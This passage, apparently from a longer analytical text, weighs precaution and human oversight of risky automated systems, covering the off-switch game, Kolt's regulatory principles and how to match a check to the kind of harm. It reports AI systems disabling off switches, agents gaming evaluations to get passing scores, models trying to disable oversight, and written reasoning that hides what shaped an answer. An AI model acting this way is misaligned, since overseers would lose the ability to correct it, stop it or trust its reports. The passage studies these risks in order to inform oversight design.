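The principle covers only risks that are both fat-tailed and systemic, meaning that the harm can spread through the whole system. Taleb and colleagues think ordinary risk management is enough for small amounts of nuclear energy, because an accident would be local and scientists have studied the dangers at length. They also reject the common objection that the principle would forbid crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death does not cause everyone else's. Knight Capital's losses would fall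 outside the principle because they fell mainly on one firm, but a false alarm that started a nuclear war would probably be covered.

They do apply the principle to genetically modified crops, since modified genes can spread to wild plants and a single crop can cover huge areas. This is less convincing, because they explain how a mistake could spread but not how it would lead to ruin.

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation, inaction and everything in between can create risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option. He thinks people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and tend to assume nature is harmless.

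Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. This distinction deals with many everyday cases, but not with choices where both options could lead to ruin. If a new technology might cause a global catastrophe and might also prevent one, the expected harm is infinite either way. People then have to compare the probabilities, which the argument from infinity was supposed to make unnecessary.

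Their practical advice applies even when the possible losses are finite. They recommend barriers that keep failures local, and they would rather remove a source of danger than add an intervention with side effects. Checks can have such side effects too, as when AWS health checks removed working equipment.

### Paying to keep a choice open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) accepts extra precautions against worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. If the harm would be irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, he thinks they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later.

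Suppose a company is considering releasing a system that it could never recall. The system has a 90% chance of gaining $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $200 million, so releasing it now would lose $11 million on average. If a $1 million trial would reveal which outcome to expect, the company could run the trial and release the system only if it was safe, for an average gain of $8 million.

The value of waiting depends on what the company can learn. If the trial misses half of the dangerous systems, the company loses $2 million on average by running it and releasing whatever passes, so it should not release the system at all. A delay that produces no information still costs money, and it helps only if it gives people time to prepare for the harm.

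### The off-switch game

An off switch also gives people the option to prevent harm later, but it is worthless if the machine can disable it. A machine with a fixed goal may have a reason to do so, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is turned off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine would do better to leave the switch alone.

In their model, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise the action's value to the person, but it has only an estimate of that value.

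Suppose that an action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. If the robot acts immediately, the average value is

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49.

Switching off is worth zero. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average value is 0.99. The robot therefore does better by waiting, even though it is 99% sure the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad.

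People also make mistakes. If the person errs at a rate e in both directions, the value of waiting is

0.99 × (1 − e) − 0.5 × e = 0.99 − 1.49e.

This value falls to 0.49 when e is about 34%. If e is higher, the robot would produce more value by ignoring her. This is the cost-benefit rule with a review cost of zero. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of bad actions and wrongly stops 2% of good ones still raises the value from 0.49 to 0.54, but a review cost of 0.05 would cancel the gain.

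The advantage of waiting also depends on the robot's uncertainty. If its estimate follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, letting a perfect judge decide adds about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it adds only about 0.004. For an imperfect judge, the formula is

advantage = σ² × s − |μ| × C,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the robot's estimate. C is the chance that the person overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The sensitivity s measures how much more likely she is to allow an action when its value rises. If she decides at random, s is zero and deferring to her cannot help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

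An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. It would then defer more readily, but it would choose worse actions and not be much use. The loss of value is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Their model of human error probably underestimates how often reviewers miss serious dangers. It assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. Under one setting of their formula, a person would wrongly stop about 27% of actions worth +1 but would practically never allow one worth −50. The experiments on rare targets and permission prompts suggest that people make serious mistakes too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and any belief about the action's value. The robot's best choice then depends on five statistics.

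A more serious limitation is that the robot in the model wants whatever the person wants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get passing scores, so they lacked the robot's reason to accept correction. The person is also the robot's only source of information in the model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The game is a good argument for designing machines that treat their goals as uncertain, but it does not show that existing machines will leave their off switches alone.

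### Benefits that checks prevent

Checks can deprive people of something useful. Suppose a tenant would pay up to $50 for help with a letter to a landlord. An AI service writes it for $5, but 1 letter in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs the tenant $10,000, an average of $10 per letter. The tenant gains $35 on average. If the law requires a lawyer to review every letter for $100, the tenant will go without help, even if the lawyer never makes a mistake.

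In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2023) objects that broad requirements for human oversight may make automated professional services too expensive for the people who would benefit most, those who cannot afford a human professional.

People usually suggest reviewing only high-stakes cases, such as letters about an eviction. That works if somebody can identify those cases cheaply. It also matters who bears the harm. The tenant can reasonably accept a small risk to save money, but a company that saves money by putting other people at risk needs a better justification.

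### Delay in an emergency

Waiting for approval can be more dangerous than the action itself. Suppose a program can block a cyberattack that costs a company $10,000 a minute, but approval takes five minutes. The delay adds $50,000 to the right-hand side of the cost-benefit rule. With the same reviewer as before, the approval gate would be worthwhile only if a mistaken block cost more than about $625 million.

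People can avoid the delay by deciding in advance what the program may do. The company could let it disconnect any single computer on its own but require approval to shut down the whole network. After the Überlingen collision, investigators likewise wanted pilots to have one fixed rule for when instructions conflicted.

This reply is strong for foreseen emergencies. In an unforeseen one, the prepared limits may be too strict or too loose. A default action can help if nobody answers in time, but only where one option is clearly safer. For a trading program the safer default is usually to stop, whereas a ventilator must keep running.

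### False reassurance

A weak check can make things worse if people take more risks because of it. If a reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, the owner would have to run five times as many actions to bring the total harm back to its original level. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, running 16% more actions would be enough.

This is the mechanism behind Green's complaint that human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. A check can also change people's behaviour in other ways, as when investors sell early because they expect a trading halt.

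The best way to avoid false reassurance from a check is to measure how much it catches, for example with planted test cases, and to limit the system's use accordingly. An owner who knows that reviewers miss 86% of dangerous commands has little reason to feel reassured. But nobody can plant a true black swan, so the owner should not rely on the measured figure to predict whether the check would catch one.

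### Faster rivals

A firm may know that a check is worthwhile and still skip it, because much of the harm would fall on other people. If the firm would bear only a tenth of the loss, the $15,000 threshold becomes $150,000. Between those two figures, the check is worthwhile for society but not for the firm. Kolt makes the same point about AI developers, who do not pay for diffuse harm to society and so have limited reason to prevent it.

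Competition can lead firms to skip checks even when they would all earn more by keeping them. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year if both use careful checks. If only one skips them, it moves faster and earns $13 million, while its rival earns $4 million. If both skip them, accidents and lost trust reduce each firm's earnings to $7 million. Whatever the other firm does, each earns $3 million more by skipping the checks, so both skip them and each earns $7 million instead of $10 million.

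The objection is weaker when a careless firm pays for its own failures. Knight Capital bore most of its losses, so its careful rivals had little reason to match its speed. The objection is stronger when accidents are so rare that a careless firm can win the market before having one.

A rule that applies to every firm can remove the advantage of skipping checks. In the example, a fine of just over $3 million would be enough if inspectors caught every offender, but it would have to exceed $12 million if they caught one in four. A firm that expected to go bankrupt after a serious accident might ignore even the larger fine, so inspectors would also need the power to stop its system.

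The same reasoning supports a coordinated slowdown in AI development over a pause by one company. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 suggest that a leading developer can withstand a brief pause. But a company that stopped alone for a year would probably lose customers and staff to its rivals, and the most dangerous work might move to a less careful developer.

A coordinated slowdown works only if it includes the fastest rivals and they can verify what the others are doing. The talks on autonomous weapons show how hard it is to get the leading powers to agree. A slowdown would also delay useful products and, as Kolt warns of heavy restrictions in general, could hold back tools that make AI safer. These are good reasons to limit a slowdown and use the time for specific safety work, but they don't justify letting the least careful developer set the pace for everyone.

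### Kolt's five principles

Kolt proposes five principles to guide the design of rules for AI systems that could cause rare, society-wide harm. He does not present them as a complete set of rules.

1. Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm. They could test advanced systems themselves, require developers to disclose the results of audits, and protect employees who report dangers.
2. They should use several different methods whose failures are unlikely to coincide.
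3. Their methods should still work when there are many more systems doing more complex tasks.
4. They should keep testing new methods and drop those that fail.
5. When they weigh costs against benefits, they should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

The case for anticipation rests on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Kolt noted in 2023 that a public database existed for accidents involving AI products but not for accidents during research. That gap now looks important, because the Hugging Face attack and AISI's incident both happened during tests.

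Using varied methods, like giving two reviewers different information, makes checks less likely to miss the same harmful actions. Three independent checks that each catch 80% of harmful actions let only 0.8% through, but if all three miss the same ones, 20% get through. Kolt would spread the rules along the whole supply chain, for example by making chip manufacturers and cloud-computing companies vet their customers. Such vetting could also help verify a slowdown, because developers need a lot of computing power to train advanced models.

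Kolt thinks human oversight does not scale, because no organisation could afford enough people to watch many fast systems. He would invest in automated auditing instead. As with other automated monitors, regulators would need a way to check that these auditors do not share the faults of the systems they audit.

His example of experimentation is a scheme that pays people to report flaws in high-risk systems. Regulators would offer randomly chosen groups different rewards, see which rewards produced the most useful reports, and then plant flaws to find out whether anyone noticed them. Few existing oversight rules have been tested this way.

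The principle of giving worst cases extra weight is harder to apply, because Kolt does not say how much to add. An extreme version, maximin, always chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It would accept a certain loss of $1 over a gamble with a 99.9999% chance of gaining $1 million and a 0.0001% chance of losing $2. Sunstein, whose work Kolt discusses, thinks maximin is generally a poor guide but useful when nobody can assign probabilities to a catastrophe. COLD, the method that gave large forest fires extra weight, is more moderate and required very little sacrifice in the forest-fire model.

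### Should AI ever be fully autonomous?

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, propose a general ban on fully autonomous AI instead of weighing each case. They distinguish three levels of autonomy. A system at level 1 achieves goals that people set, one at level 2 also adapts to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 can develop its own goals. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no "responsible human oversight".

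The most serious of their twelve arguments is that a system might replace its assigned goal with one that endangers humanity. They cite experiments in which advanced models tried to disable oversight, although the researchers had strongly urged the models to pursue a goal. They also point out that a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, which can mislead a person who reads it.

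Some other arguments are weaker. Media reports of AI incidents rose from fewer than 100 to more than 600 after February 2023, but far more people were using AI by then and journalists were paying more attention. Job losses may be a reason to slow automation, but they are not evidence that human oversight prevents accidents.

The position is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The ban would not cover a driverless taxi, which does not set its own goals because it goes where its passenger asks. Yet Adewumi and colleagues say that level 2 autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's existence if nobody oversees them. That example suggests that a system's power to do harm matters at least as much as whether it sets its own goals.

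They consider the objection that people slow progress down, and reply that removing people would make them redundant and deprive them of a sense of value. That is a real loss, but it does not address the harm to a patient who would have received a treatment sooner. Another objection is that laws and companies' safety measures already control the risks. They reply that these measures do not guarantee safety. Human oversight does not guarantee it either. They list blind trust in AI as a danger, and overseers are prone to it too.

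Under the proposal, developers and others in each field decide what form oversight takes, which makes it flexible but hard to enforce. A more specific rule would bar any system from changing its own goals or permissions without a person's approval. These changes could have lasting effects, but requests for them should be rare, so reviewing them would cost little. If a system made one request a month and each review cost $1,000, the total would be $12,000 a year.

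### Matching the check to the harm

The choice of check depends mainly on whether people can reverse the harm and how fast it develops. For fast, irreversible harm, it also matters whether the action can wait. A payment may be impossible to recover seconds after it is sent, but an approval gate can still work because the payment isn't sent until somebody approves it. When a plane is about to hit the ground, there is no time for approval, so the response has to be automatic.

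These matches are starting points, and an owner can combine them. If a failure could ruin the whole system, none of the four options is enough unless something also limits how far the harm can spread.

| Can people reverse the harm? | How fast does it develop? | Main check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, cheaply | At any speed | No human check on each action, but saved copies | An agent edits a draft |
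| Yes, but it is costly while it lasts | Too fast for people | Automatic pause | A faulty update crashes computers |
| Yes, but it is costly while it lasts | Over minutes or hours | Supervision, with a tested way to stop | A cloud service starts to fail |
| No | Too fast for people, but the action can wait | Approval gate | An agent asks to make a large payment |
| No | Too fast for people, and stopping is safe | Automatic pause, with fixed limits on losses | A trading program sends faulty orders |
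| No | Too fast for people, and stopping is unsafe | No human check at that moment, but a tested automatic response | A fighter jet is about to hit the ground |
| No | Over minutes or hours | Approval gate for listed actions and supervision for the rest | An agent works on live customer records |
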